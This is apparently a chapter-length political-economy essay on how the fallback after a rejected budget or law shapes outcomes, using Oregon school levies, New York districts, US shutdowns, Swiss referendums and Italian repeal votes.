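In the simplest version of the model, no budget fails, because the agency knows exactly how much voters will accept. But in Oregon, 42 of the 111 districts lost their first vote. All 42 eventually passed a budget, some only on the fourth attempt.

Ladha and colleagues attribute the failures partly to boards' mistakes about turnout and voters' preferences. Boards seem to have aimed for a slim majority, with an expected Yes share of 53.5 percent on the first vote. Ladha and colleagues estimate that asking for $50 too much per student in an average district would cut that share to 44.6 percent. A board that asked for as much as it thought voters would approve could therefore lose because of a small error.

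This makes a bad fallback more harmful than the simple model suggests. When the board guesses correctly, voters pay too much for their schools. When it guesses wrong and runs out of attempts or time, the schools close for a while, which neither side wanted. Such closures were rare, but some lasted several months.

### The fallback that voters imagined

Voters respond to the fallback they imagine, which may be worse than the real one. Oregon gave school districts an average of $229 per student, which they would have received even if voters rejected the proposal. Ladha and colleagues estimated that voters behaved almost exactly as if this aid did not exist.

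Suppose the median voter's ideal budget is 100 and the true fallback is 60, including 30 in state aid. A voter who knows this will accept up to 140. A voter who doesn't know about the aid thinks the fallback is 30 and will accept what looks like a budget of 170. The board then adds the 30 in aid, so actual spending is 200. Overlooking the aid has raised spending by 60, half because the voter underestimated the fallback and half because the voter underestimated the proposed budget.

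In Oregon, the second effect alone raised proposed spending by about 30 percent, roughly twice as much as the closure threat, which could add another 14.3 percent. The average grant was larger than the $211 threshold, so nearly every district would have been above the threshold if voters had taken the aid into account. Many voters may have supported large budgets to prevent closures that were not a serious danger.

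These estimates are based on how people voted, so they don't establish what voters knew. Some may have known about the aid and ignored it for other reasons. The pattern also doesn't seem to be universal, because Romer and colleagues generally did not find a similar one when they looked in New York. But if ignorance was the cause in Oregon, telling voters what would happen after a No could have restrained school boards more than changing the law did. The same would apply to an AI proposer whose work voters could not check.

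### Oregon's safety net

In May 1987, Oregon voters approved a new reversion rule by 56 to 44 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon 1987 ballot measures*. Section 11a of the state constitution let a school district levy as much for operating costs as it had in the preceding year, even if voters rejected its budget. Oregonians called this the "safety net." Ten years earlier, they had rejected a similar measure that would have let boards levy up to 6 percent more than the previous year after two defeats, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 1, Elections for School District Levies Amendment (May 1977)*. In the Romer-Rosenthal model, letting a board tax voters after they have said no could protect them, though they might understandably dislike such a rule.

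Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) used the change to retest the theory in *The twilight of the setter* and found that the safety net sharply limited school boards' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by using the fallback as a threat. This is stronger evidence than the comparison from 1971, because the fallback changed while each district's 1916 history stayed the same. It still isn't quite an experiment, because voters adopted the safety net themselves and Oregon's economy had been sluggish for years, so resistance to school taxes might have grown anyway.

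The new rule made last year's levy the fallback for this year, which is an endogenous status quo. It therefore protected budgets that boards had won under the old threat. A board that had used a fallback of 40 to get 160 now had a fallback of 160 under the safety net, and voters who wanted 100 could not force it down. If rising costs increased the median voter's ideal by 4 percent a year, that ideal would take about twelve years to reach 160. Until then, the board could keep its levy at 160 but could not win an increase.

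A board that had recently kept its levy low was in the opposite position. The Christian Science Monitor reported that levy defeats hit Gresham and Oregon City especially hard because both districts had used other funds to reduce their levies the year before, and the lower levy then became their fallback. Such a rule gives boards a reason to keep their levies from falling, even in years when they don't need the money.

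Voters used their new freedom to reject school levies. By late September 1987, 37 of Oregon's 304 districts, with about 15 percent of the state's public-school students, were operating on the safety net. Critics started to call the rule a "safety noose." After Hillsboro voters rejected a $2.5 million levy, the district cut 50 teachers and all funding for sports, including a state championship football team. La Grande lost band, choir, drama and transportation for rural students.

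These cuts don't prove that the fallback was too low. If voters had previously approved large budgets only to keep the schools open, we would expect some cuts once the threat of closure was gone. But the safety net froze the levy in dollars, so at 4 percent inflation it would lose about 7.5 percent of its real value in two years. Mathis (1989), in *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week*, reported that 48 districts were by then on the safety net. One of them, Josephine County, had no physical-education, music or art teachers and had laid off 65 employees in two years. State officials put it and seven other districts in a new category, "All Options Exhausted."

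As inflation eroded the value of the frozen levy, a board could again use a low fallback to win more than the median voter wanted, though the threat was milder than before. If the median voter's ideal is 100 and inflation has reduced the fallback to 90, a board can get 110. A fallback that rose with prices would have prevented this. In May 1989 the legislature asked voters to approve something close to this by giving the 100 districts without permanent tax bases ones that could grow by up to 6 percent a year. Almost 59 percent voted No, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Ballot Measure 1 (May 1989)*.

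The safety-net period ended soon afterward. In November 1990, voters capped school property taxes and required the state to replace the lost revenue (Linhares 2011, *Recent History of Oregon's Property Tax System*). School boards have since sought money mainly from the state.

### Small and large districts in New York

New York gave its school districts a much milder fallback. If voters rejected a budget, the district could adopt a "contingency" budget that covered salaries and other ordinary expenses, though it might have to drop activities such as interscholastic sports. State officials had chosen this rule partly to prevent school closures like those in other states. Romer and colleagues studied 544 districts outside the cities in 1975–76, all of which had to hold at least one budget vote. They found no important difference in spending between districts that ended up using contingency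 budgets and those that did not.

They then used the votes to infer what boards wanted. A board that spends as much as voters will allow should win or lose narrowly, because it raises its proposal until only about half the voters still support it, while a board that aims for the median voter's ideal should often win easily. The results differed greatly with district size.

| Students in district | Average Yes share, first vote | Districts that lost the first vote | Average Yes share, second vote |
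|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3,000 | 63.9% | 75 of 362 (21%) | 51.4% |
| 3,000–6,000 | 55.0% | 34 of 111 (31%) | 50.8% |
| Over 6,000 | 49.9% | 33 of 71 (46%) | 48.1% |

Large districts seem to behave like the model's spending-maximizing agency, while small ones seem closer to a board that tries to please the median voter. This is plausible because residents of a small district can monitor their board more closely. But residents of large districts may also disagree more with each other, which can reduce the Yes share by itself.

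Suppose two boards each propose a budget of 100, their median voter's ideal, against a fallback of 80. Everyone with an ideal above 90 votes Yes. If the first board's voters have ideals spread evenly between 80 and 120, its budget gets 75 percent of the vote. If the second board's voters have ideals spread evenly between 50 and 150, its budget gets only 60 percent, although both boards proposed what their median voter wanted.

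Romer and colleagues tried to separate these explanations statistically and concluded that size mattered mainly because larger districts had more varied voters. Boards' ambitions may still have played some part. A district with 10,000 students spent an estimated 9.6 percent more per student than a similar one with 1,000, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of this came from ambitious boards and how much from residents who wanted to spend more. They also couldn't observe the fallback in districts that never adopted a contingency budget, so they couldn't directly check whether large districts exploited it.

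Second proposals got close to 50 percent of the vote in districts of every size, which is harder to explain by disagreement alone. A board that had misjudged the median voter would probably correct its proposal and then win comfortably. Romer and colleagues take the close results as a sign that the boards that lost the first vote were the ones that had decided to play "hardball." If so, some small districts had ambitious boards too.

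They also simulated using a higher voting threshold to restrain spending. Average spending would fall by about 5 percent if approval required 60 percent of the vote instead of a simple majority, and by about 9 percent if it required two-thirds. The district with the largest reduction, which had won only 45 percent of the vote, would propose 28 percent less under a two-thirds rule. Many small districts would hardly change, since they already won by large margins. The simulation assumes that boards would lower their proposals enough to keep the same margin of safety. If they did not, more proposals would be rejected, which is tolerable if rejection only cancels school sports for a year but much less so if it closes the schools.

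## What happens when rejection makes a law or budget expire?

A school district that has to close after a failed budget vote has a sunset default, because voters who reject the new budget can't keep what they already have. In the first numerical example, the loss from a rejection was three times as large when the old law also expired.

Expiration can also let a proposer add provisions to a law that voters would otherwise reject. Suppose a food-safety law is worth 20 a year to voters, and the proposer wants to attach a provision that leaves them 15 worse off. If the old law stays in force after a rejection, voters reject the package and keep their 20. If the old law expires, they get 5 by accepting the package and nothing by rejecting it, so they accept.

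Now take a law that has become harmful and is worth −5 to voters. If it lasts until someone repeals it, a proposer who likes it can keep it by doing nothing. If it expires, the proposer needs voters to renew it, and they will refuse unless it improves by at least 5. Expiry therefore works well for laws that few people would miss, but badly for laws that people depend on.

### The case for expiry

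Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. This difference matters a great deal when it is hard to pass laws. Repealing a US federal law normally requires the approval of both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, but a temporary law lapses without any action by Congress.

The argument is as old as the US Constitution, which limits army appropriations to two years. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit in *Federalist 26* because it would force legislators to reconsider the army regularly and vote on it in front of their constituents, and would give the opposition a chance to warn the public each time. In the First Congress, Elbridge Gerry wanted an end date on import duties because otherwise the president or a single chamber could block their repeal. Voters in models like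 Dziuda and Loeper's reject a permanent tax out of the same fear.

Gersen thinks expiry is most useful for newly recognized risks, such as terrorism after September 2001, because legislators know little when they first act and more when the law comes up for renewal. Congress renewed most of the expiring parts of the USA PATRIOT Act in March 2006 after an intense debate. It had let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004, despite proposals to make the ban permanent. A law can lapse even when most legislators still support it, because the obstacles that prevent repeal can also prevent renewal.

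Gersen also doubts part of Hamilton's argument. A temporary law may be easier to pass, and legislators may examine it less carefully each time they renew it. Easy renewals could then keep a bad policy going longer than a permanent law would.

Legal scholars call the tendency to leave laws unchanged "status quo bias." Kysar (2019), in *Dynamic Legislation*, agrees that it is a problem in Congress and attributes it to supermajority rules and the committee system as well as the Constitution. But Kysar considers the threat of expiry a poor remedy, because the threat does damage even when legislators reach a deal in time. In 2011, for example, a ratings agency downgraded US government bonds, citing the brinkmanship over fiscal policy.

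Kysar prefers laws that adjust by formula, as tax brackets do when they rise with inflation. This seems a good way to address drift, such as the falling real value of a minimum wage. It helps less with decay, since nobody in 1900 could have written a formula that turned rules for horses into rules for cars.

### The case against expiry

In the earlier article *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) recommends a presumption against temporary laws. Each time a law's end date approaches, politicians can again extract support from the groups that would lose if it expired. Businesses and public agencies can't plan around a rule that may be gone in a year. End dates also don't reliably make legislators think harder, because interest groups can stop them from using what they have learned.

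The US tax code is Kysar's main example. A congressional list from 2010 contains 251 expiring tax provisions, compared with eighteen on a similar list from 1990 and fifteen on one from 1991. An end date makes a tax cut look cheaper, because the official estimate counts only the years before it expires. This incentive explains the increase better than any growth in Congress's interest in reviewing its work.

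Kysar would relax the presumption for emergencies and experiments, which are close to the cases where Gersen thinks expiry is best. So they disagree mostly about ordinary taxes and spending.

Romer and Rosenthal warn that sunset laws may strengthen agencies, especially if the reviews overload Congress. Under the 1976 bill, committees swamped by reviews every five years might become lax about agencies whose work a majority would never allow to stop, and those agencies could then win larger budgets. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that a fallback above zero would control spending on important programs better.

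The point about overload would apply even more to voters, who have less time than a congressional committee. If all of an AI system's laws expired regularly and the public had to renew each one, most people would probably approve the essential ones without reading them.

### What stops when federal funding lapses

The US government applies the harshest version of this rule on a large scale. Congress funds the routine work of most federal agencies through twelve appropriations bills a year, or through a stopgap called a continuing resolution, which usually extends existing funding for a few weeks or months. If legislators or the president reject both, that funding falls to zero, as it does in a school district with no tax base when voters reject its budget.

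According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Gaps* (2026), if neither kind of bill passes in time, the Antideficiency Act generally bars agencies from spending money or signing contracts, with exceptions for work such as protecting life and property. Employees who do excepted work continue without pay, and the rest are furloughed, which means they are put on forced unpaid leave. Both groups have generally received back pay afterward.

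All twelve bills lapsed on 1 October 2025, and funding did not return until 12 November, after 42 full days. Two weeks before funding returned, the Congressional Budget Office's *A Quantitative Analysis of the Effects of the Government Shutdown* (2025) estimated the effects of a shutdown of several possible lengths, including the six weeks it actually lasted. In the six-week scenario, the government delayed $54 billion of spending, and economic output in the last quarter of 2025 was $28 billion lower than it would otherwise have been. On average, about 650,000 employees were on furlough and 600,000 worked without pay.

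CBO expected the economy to recover most of that output once funding resumed. It estimated the permanent loss at $11 billion, about 0.04 percent of a year's GDP, because furloughed employees could not make up the hours they had missed. Its estimates for four-week and eight-week shutdowns were $7 billion and $14 billion, or a little under $2 billion per week.

This is a fair estimate of lost output, but it doesn't capture hardship well because it treats late payments as made up when they arrive. Those payments include food aid, which CBO thought had an even chance of stopping in November, and a later payment may not make up for a month in which a family went without groceries.

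The deal that ended the shutdown contained three full-year bills and a stopgap for the other nine that lasted until 30 January 2026. A three-day lapse followed. Starting 14 February, the Department of Homeland Security went without funding for 75 full days, the longest gap on record. The Border Patrol and Immigration and Customs Enforcement waited longer, until 10 June, according to CRS's *Lapses in DHS Appropriations*.

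### Does the threat force a decision?

If a bad fallback makes people decide, a worse one should make them decide faster. A legal change in the United States allows a rough test of this. Until 1980, federal agencies cut back a little when their funding lapsed but mostly kept working, and Congress approved the spending afterward. Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti then issued opinions in 1980 and 1981 that required agencies to begin shutting down when their funding lapsed. The averages below are calculated from the dates CRS lists.

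| Fiscal years | What agencies did in a gap | Number of gaps | Average length | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1980 | Mostly kept working | 6 | 11 days | 17 days |
| 1982–1991 | Had to begin closing | 9 | 2 days | 3 days |
| 1996–2026 | Had to begin closing | 8 | 25 days | 75 days |

The harsher rule seems to have worked well at first. Gaps shrank from eleven days to two, and most of the short ones fell on weekends, when they did little harm. But gaps have since become longer than ever, though the rule hasn't changed. A threat makes both sides settle only if each expects to suffer from it. If each side thinks voters will blame the other, both may prefer to wait, as in Callander and Martin's account of why an opposition leaves problems unsolved.

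The table can't show how many gaps the threat prevented, and American parties changed in many other ways over these fifty years. Still, the last row makes it hard to believe that a bad enough fallback guarantees a quick agreement.

When Congress does make a decision, it often just postpones the matter, which is not quite the regular reconsideration that Hamilton had in mind. Since the 1977 fiscal year it has passed all its regular appropriations bills on time in only four years. In August 2026 senators proposed a stopgap to 11 December almost two months before the old funding ran out, which was unusually early, according to AP's *What's in the Senate funding deal to avoid government shutdown* (2026). By the end of November Congress still hadn't finished the full-year bills, and Trapnell reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) that the most likely outcome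 was another stopgap, into February or March.

Stopgaps also attract additions like the one in the food-safety example. In November 1995 President Clinton vetoed a stopgap because it would have raised Medicare premiums, and a five-day shutdown followed. In 2026 the White House wanted to attach money for its Golden Dome missile-defense program to the December stopgap. Such requests can fail, as when senators left a $1 billion request for new battleships out of the August bill, but the threat of a shutdown gives them a better chance than they would have alone.

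### Budgets that continue automatically

The obvious alternative is to keep paying for everything until Congress agrees on something new. Congress has considered several such rules, but CRS notes that it has never adopted one permanently. Just before the October 2013 shutdown, it passed a narrow version to protect the pay of soldiers and some defense workers. Roll Call's *Appropriators ponder alternatives to annual shutdown threats* (2026) reported that the idea returned after the long lapses of 2025 and 2026, with Senator James Lankford among its advocates.

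The proposals differ in how easy they make it for Congress not to act. Senate bill S. 2806 would continue funding at existing levels, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2025). The House's *Government Shutdown Prevention Act of 2025* would provide 94 percent of the previous year's rate for the first 90 days. Another House bill, the *Prevent Government Shutdowns Act of 2025*, combines automatic funding with consequences for failing to pass a budget.

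The choice of percentage can determine the budget. Suppose last year's budget was 100, one party wants 110 and the other wants 90, and nothing passes unless both agree. Suppose also that each party prefers amounts closer to the one it wants.

If failure means no budget, both parties would accept anything from just above 0 to 180. If failure means a budget of 100, the first party rejects every cut and the second rejects every increase, so the budget stays at 100. If failure means 94, the first party rejects anything lower and the second rejects anything higher, so the second party gets a cut of 6 without having to pass it.

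Inflation has a similar effect. At 3 percent a year, a budget frozen at 100 is worth about 92 after three years, so the party that wants less spending can get it by waiting. EconoFact, a site where economists explain policy, describes a version that would remove this advantage by adjusting the budget for inflation. It also reports that a Republican bill with automatic cuts met resistance because it looked like an indirect way to reduce spending.

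Supporters of automatic funding, such as the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget in *Congress Could End Government Shutdown Drama Once and For All*, stress the needless costs of shutdowns. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, argues in *An Automatic Continuing Resolution Is Not a Good Solution for Government Shutdowns* that automatic funding would become less adequate and less well allocated over time, and that Congress might stop writing proper budgets.

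Some evidence supports the first worry. GAO's *Defense Budget* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, found that ordinary stopgaps had caused delays and higher costs in several Defense Department activities. The department has operated under stopgaps in 37 of the past 49 years. Automatic stopgaps would presumably cause the same problems, and could last longer.

North Carolina's experience supports the second worry. A 2016 state law lets agencies keep spending up to the previous year's recurring amount if no new budget passes. Governor Roy Cooper vetoed the budget in June 2019, largely over extending Medicaid. The state didn't shut down, but it had no comprehensive new budget until November 2021, and legislators passed a series of smaller spending bills instead. Oregon's safety net for schools was a similar rule and also left a growing number of districts on old budgets.

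A short period without a law can still do less harm than a long one under an old law. With the yearly gaps from the first example (30 without the law, 10 with the old one), the harm is about 3.4 for 42 days of expiry and about 22 for 28 months of automatic continuation. Expiry would have to do roughly nineteen times as much harm per day as an outdated budget for the totals to be equal. That is quite possible for closed schools or unpaid food aid, but probably not for a delayed research contract.

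### Swiss laws that apply before the vote

Swiss urgent laws that voters reject expire after a grace period. Under Article 165 of the Swiss constitution, a majority of all the members of each chamber can declare a law urgent. If voters later reject the law, it stays in force until one year after parliament passed it, so a No vote has no immediate effect.

Opponents of the Covid-19 Act, which governed much of the country's pandemic policy and financial aid, forced three votes under this rule.

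| Vote | Subject | Passed by parliament | End date after a No | Yes share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 June 2021 | The original act | September 2020 | September 2021 | 60.2% |
| 28 November 2021 | Amendments, including the Covid certificate | March 2021 | March 2022 | 62.0% |
| 18 June 2023 | Extension of some provisions to mid-2024 | December 2022 | December 2023 | 61.9% |

A No would have left between three and a half and six months to arrange a replacement. If an equally good law could have taken effect in that time, the delay cost would have been zero. But the constitution forbids renewing a rejected urgent law. In *Wie streng ist das Erneuerungsverbot in Artikel 165 Absatz 4 BV auszulegen?*, an article on that ban, Sahlfeld (2022) estimates that the ordinary procedure takes at least two years. Unless parliament passed an urgent measure different enough to avoid the ban, the gap would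 have lasted more than a year.

The first of these votes took place on the day that voters rejected the CO2 Act. On the same day, 56.6 percent approved an ordinary anti-terrorism law, even though rejecting it would also have left the old law in place. People's opinions of the three laws are enough to explain the results, so the votes don't show that people approved the Covid-19 Act because they were afraid of losing it, or rejected the CO2 Act because most of the old climate law would remain.

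It was also unclear which rules would have remained in force after a No in June 2021. By then parliament had amended the act several times, and those amendments were not on the ballot. Sahlfeld discusses a possible rump law, in which later amendments survive without the basic provisions they rely on. A colleague, Patrick Mägli, argues that urgent amendments should lapse together with the original act. Since lawyers debated this, few voters can have known exactly what a No would mean.

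Sahlfeld wrote in 2022 that the ban on renewal had never applied because voters had never rejected an urgent law. Voters said Yes again in the third Covid-19 vote, in 2023. But in September 1997, under the previous constitution, 50.8 percent of voters rejected an urgent decree that had cut unemployment benefits since the start of that year.

Sahlfeld reports two explanations for why voters usually approve urgent laws. Voters tend to accept what has already been done, and they find a law easier to accept if it is temporary. The second explanation fits the earlier example of a crisis tax, which the deciding voter rejected as a permanent law but accepted for one year. Parliament also tends to use the urgent procedure for crises in which it largely agrees, which may make approval more likely. In September 2022, for example, the larger chamber voted 165 to 14 to declare a law on winter electricity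 urgent.

The 1997 vote suggests another explanation, which is the difference in what applies after a law expires. Expiry of the Covid-19 Act's aid programs would have left the people who relied on them with nothing in their place, whereas expiry of the 1996 decree brought back the older, more generous benefits. Expiry threatens voters only if they would be worse off afterward, so they have good reason to let an urgent law lapse when it takes something away from them.

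### How Italy avoids a legal gap

Under Article 75 of the Italian constitution, 500,000 voters can demand a referendum on repealing all or part of a law. A successful repeal removes the text without replacing it, so a Yes vote leaves the same gap as a No vote on renewing an expiring law.

Italy's Constitutional Court decides beforehand whether each referendum question may go to a vote. It allows gaps in many areas of law, but not where the constitution requires a law to exist. For instance, it must always be possible to elect Parliament, so what remains of an election law after a partial repeal has to work immediately. In Judgment 32 of 1993, the Court admitted a question on the Senate's election law because the surviving text still formed a usable system, and voters approved the repeal that April. In Judgment 13 of 2012, it blocked two questions that sought to repeal the 2005 election law.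 The campaigners had argued that repeal would revive the previous law. The Court held that it would not, so repeal would have left Italy without a complete set of rules for its next election.

This requirement protects voters from a dangerous fallback, but it also limits what they can reject. Campaigners have learned to delete individual words and clauses so that the remaining text forms a different rule, which makes a repeal vote fairly similar to writing a law.

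Italy's other safeguard is the option to delay a repeal. Under Article 37 of Law 352 of 1970, a repeal normally takes effect the day after the official gazette publishes the president's decree declaring it. The president can postpone this by up to 60 days if the responsible minister proposes it and the cabinet agrees. Sixty days may be enough for parliament to pass a short bill that is already drafted, but it is hardly enough to write a new law from scratch.

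## How long does a redrafted law take after a No vote?

On 7 March 2021, Swiss voters rejected a law on electronic identity (e-ID), a digital counterpart to the identity card. The No share was 64.4 percent, according to Swissvotes, a database of Swiss popular votes. Voters approved a redraft on 28 September 2025, but by early December 2026 the government still hadn't started issuing e-IDs.

Parliament passed the new law about 45 months after the No vote, and voters approved it after about 55. People will have waited at least 69 months by the time they can use what they voted for. The cost formula should measure the delay to this last date, because the law doesn't benefit its users until then.

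### From one e-ID law to the next

Under the rejected law, private companies would have issued the e-ID on the state's behalf. The Swiss federal government's *e-ID Act* page gives this as the main reason for the No. Three days after the vote, on 10 March 2021, members of parliament from all political camps submitted motions for a state e-ID that would collect little data and store it in a decentralized way. Swissinfo's *How digital civil society helped shape the Swiss e-ID* (2025) tells the story of the redraft. (It prints the year of the motions as 2025, which must be a slip, since the consultation that followed took place in autumn 2021.)

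| Stage | Period | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Motions, first consultation, drafting | March 2021 to June 2022 | 16 |
| Formal consultation, revision, debate in parliament | June 2022 to December 2024 | 30 |
| Signature collection and campaign | December 2024 to September 2025 | 9 |

The second referendum accounts for only nine of the 55 months. Most of the time went into working out what to propose and getting it through parliament.

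Some of that work was interpreting the No vote. In the first consultation, officials asked whether people wanted an e-ID only for dealing with the authorities or also as a basis for other documents, such as digital library cards. Dozens of groups replied, including the Digital Society, an association that had campaigned against the 2021 law but had no objection to an e-ID as such. Its managing director, Erik Schönenberger, called the process "exemplary," and the association supported the redraft in 2025. The Pirate Party also took part but still opposed the redraft.

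The new law makes the federal government the only issuer and keeps personal data on the user's phone instead of in a central database. The e-ID is free and voluntary. Someone buying alcohol will be able to prove they are over 18 without revealing their date of birth, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss voters to decide* (2025).

The Swiss federal government's *e-ID law approved at the ballot box* (2025) reports a Yes share of 50.39 percent for the new law. The old one had received 35.6 percent. The switch to a state e-ID probably won over many of the new supporters, since it met the main objection. But people may also have become more used to the idea, since more than four years passed between the votes. The referendum committee thought the new law repeated the old one's mistakes on privacy, and almost half of voters sided with the committee.

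### From approval to launch

The text kept changing in practice after voters approved it. The Swiss federal government's *Strengthening acceptance of e-ID with additional measures* (2026) describes how officials responded to the narrow result by acting on some of the opponents' criticisms, which did not require another referendum. For example, companies will have to list in a public register the data they want, and only legally authorized ones will be able to retrieve a user's social-security number.

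Other changes made the e-ID less useful. Parliament cut 1.7 million francs from the 2026 budget, and the government dropped its plans to connect the system to foreign ones and to offer a backup service. The Federal Supreme Court was also considering complaints about the referendum, so in February 2026 the government could not yet confirm the result or bring the law into force.

The launch date slipped twice. Before the vote, the government had hoped to launch the e-ID in the third quarter of 2026, but by February it was planning for 1 December. In June, the Federal Office of Justice postponed the launch indefinitely because recent advances in AI had made it harder to issue e-IDs safely. Netzwoche's *Die E-ID kommt später als geplant* (2026) reported that the office wanted better protection against malware and more reliable detection of deepfakes, which someone could use to impersonate an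 applicant in the online video check.

In October the office told a reporter that the underlying infrastructure would probably start operating in the first half of 2027, according to Inside IT's *Bund sucht Leitung E-ID* (2026). This infrastructure will allow the authorities to issue other digital documents, such as driving licenses. Inside IT's *Bundesrat definiert Digitalstrategie für 2027* (2026) notes that the government's digital strategy for 2027, published on 4 December, still gives no date for the e-ID itself.

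The No vote in 2021 did not cause all of this delay. A private e-ID would have needed time to launch too, and its issuers would have had to deal with deepfakes.

### Seven rejected laws

The e-ID case ended with a new law, but a fair estimate of the usual delay must also include rejected laws that nobody managed to replace. *Ergriffene Referenden von Jahr zu Jahr (seit 2012)* (Bühlmann 2024) reviews each year's optional referendums and names seven laws and decrees that voters rejected from 2014 to 2021. The table counts months from the No vote.

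| Rejected | Subject | No share | Parliament passed a replacement | Replacement took effect | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | Fund for Gripen fighter jets | 53.4% | December 2019 (67 months) | September 2020 (76) | Voters approved a spending limit, not a particular jet |
| February 2017 | Corporate tax | 59.1% | September 2018 (20) | January 2020 (35) | Narrower tax breaks, extra money for state pensions |
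| September 2017 | Pensions | 52.7% | December 2021 (51) | January 2024 (75) | State pensions only, no general rise in benefits |
| September 2020 | Tax deductions for children | 63.2% | October 2021 (12) | January 2023 (27) | Childcare costs only |
| September 2020 | Hunting | 51.9% | December 2022 (27) | December 2023, in part (38) | No power to add species to the list for preventive culling |
| March 2021 | e-ID | 64.4% | December 2024 (45) | Not yet launched (69 so far) | State issues it, data stays on the phone |
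| June 2021 | CO2 Act | 51.6% | March 2024 (33) | January 2025 (43) | No new or higher levies |

The CO2 Act is in the middle of both lists. Parliament passed the redraft 33 months after the No vote, and the redraft took effect 43 months after the vote. For the jets, "took effect" means only that the government had permission to buy them.

The size of the defeat doesn't seem to matter much. The tax deductions lost by almost as much as the e-ID, yet parliament could replace them in a year because it mostly had to delete part of the bill. The rejected version had combined a larger deduction for childcare costs with a larger general deduction for children, and parliament dropped the general deduction and passed the childcare one again. The e-ID, by contrast, needed a new system. Seven cases can't establish a rule, but it makes sense that cutting a provision is quicker than designing an alternative.

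Outside pressure probably helped too. Other countries were pressing Switzerland to abolish its special tax rules for certain international companies, so keeping the old corporate tax law was becoming risky. After the CO2 vote, when some existing measures were about to expire, parliament passed its stopgap in only six months. Swiss lawmakers can evidently act quickly when the fallback is bad and the text is short enough.

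The pension reform shows how hard a No can be to interpret. Leuzinger recounts in *Threat of referendum 'sword' keeps politicians in check* that it took seven years of work and passed parliament by a single vote. Parties on the right campaigned against it because it would have raised monthly benefits by 70 francs, while the far left opposed it because it would have raised women's retirement age from 64 to 65. A redraft that pleased one side would annoy the other. Parliament kept the higher retirement age and dropped the 70 francs, in effect treating the right's objection as the reason for the No.

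Supporters of the original may also think the redraft is worse. Bühlmann told Swissinfo that the Greens probably don't consider the new CO2 Act better than the one voters rejected.

### The risk of a second No

Opponents forced a referendum on four of the seven replacements, and all four passed. But three of them, on the jets, the state pension and the e-ID, got less than 51 percent of the vote. Slightly different campaigns could have led to a second No vote on all three.

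Attempts to redraft a law can fail for more than a decade, as they did for occupational pensions, which workers build up through their employers. In March 2010, voters rejected a cut in the rate at which savings are converted into a yearly pension. A similar cut was part of the combined reform that they rejected in 2017. Parliament then separated the cut from the state pension reform, but 67 percent voted No in September 2024, so the old rate still applied fourteen years after the first vote.

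In the earlier examples, the replacement always arrives after 4.5 years. Suppose instead that each redraft takes 4.5 years but has only an even chance of passing, and that parliament keeps trying. The average wait is then nine years. With a gap of 10 a year and a discount rate of 5 percent, the expected delay cost rises from about 40 to about 67. The wait doubles but the cost rises by less, because losses in later years are discounted more.

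### Fifteen defeats since 2000

Seven cases from a short period could still be unrepresentative. Voters rejected fifteen laws in optional referendums from 2000 to 2021, and five years have now passed since the last of those defeats, so every law can be followed for five years after its rejection. The total of fifteen fits Bühlmann's averages for that period, which are 2.9 votes a year with opponents winning 21 percent of them.

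| Outcome within five years | Rejected 2000–2013 | Rejected 2014–2021 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament replaced the law as a whole | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Parliament replaced part of it | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| No replacement | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The earlier record is much worse. Parliament fully replaced only one rejected law, on the electricity market, and passed the new version in March 2007, four and a half years after the No vote. It also revived the relief for married couples from a tax package that had failed in 2004. After voters rejected a higher price for the motorway sticker in 2013, parliament found other money for the roads the increase would have financed.

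The five laws without a replacement were a tenancy law and a pension reform from 2004, the occupational-pension cut from 2010, and two laws from 2012, one that would have fixed book prices and one that would have steered patients toward managed-care networks.

So parliament passed some kind of replacement within five years for nine of the fifteen. At most six of those replacements also took effect in that time. The numbers depend on what counts as a replacement. If the road funding is considered a different policy, for instance, the count is eight instead of nine.

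Bühlmann told Swissinfo that most rejected proposals lead to a new start. That is compatible with these figures, because a new start often fails. For example, the government drafted a second version of the 2004 pension reform, but parliament voted it down in 2010.

The lack of a replacement isn't always a loss, either, because most people may have preferred to let shops set their own book prices. The count measures how often a No becomes permanent, which matters most to voters who wanted a better version of the law.

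### How many laws face a vote at all

Most Swiss laws never go to a referendum. In both 2014 and 2015, opponents tried to challenge about 5 percent of the laws and decrees open to a referendum, and some of those attempts failed for lack of signatures. According to Bühlmann, opponents collected enough signatures against 3.4 percent of the laws of 2015, about 10 percent of those of 2018 and about 12 percent of those of 2021. The rise was uneven, with a dip to 5.6 percent in 2020.

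The pandemic may have inflated the last figure. Opponents normally have to get local authorities to certify their signatures within the same 100 days in which they collect them. The government suspended this requirement, which left more time for collecting.

Adding up the years from 2015 to 2021 gives 28 successful challenges to 402 laws and decrees, or 7 percent. This is close to the long-run rate. Leuzinger counts 177 challenges to 2,459 acts between 1874 and about 2018. Voters rejected 78 of those acts, or 3 percent of the total. Of the 402 more recent ones, they rejected nine, or about 2 percent. (Three of the nine lost in 2022, so they aren't among the fifteen above.)

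If each of the 402 laws was worth 10 a year more than its fallback, and each rejection lost 40, the average loss would be about 0.9 per law, compared with a total value of 200 per law. This small average is misleading because opponents are more likely to challenge important laws, such as a pension reform that affects nearly everyone. Many of the unchallenged laws were probably technical.

The average also leaves out what parliament does to avoid a referendum. Leuzinger's example is the energy law that voters approved in May 2017. While it was still in parliament, the left and center parties offered business groups concessions such as more money for energy-efficient renovations. One of the two large parties on the right then mostly supported the law. Redrafting the law before the vote presumably took time too, but counts of rejected laws don't include it because the law passed.

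### Oregon's repeat votes

Oregon's school boards could hold another vote far sooner. All the votes in the 1971 sample that Ladha and colleagues used to measure the threat of school closures were about the same school year.

| Vote | Districts voting | Budgets passed | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 111 | 69 | 62% |
| Second | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Third | 17 | 13 | 76% |
| Fourth | 4 | 4 | 100% |

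The average district needed 1.6 votes. State law limited the number of attempts, and the limit varied from year to year but was never more than eight.

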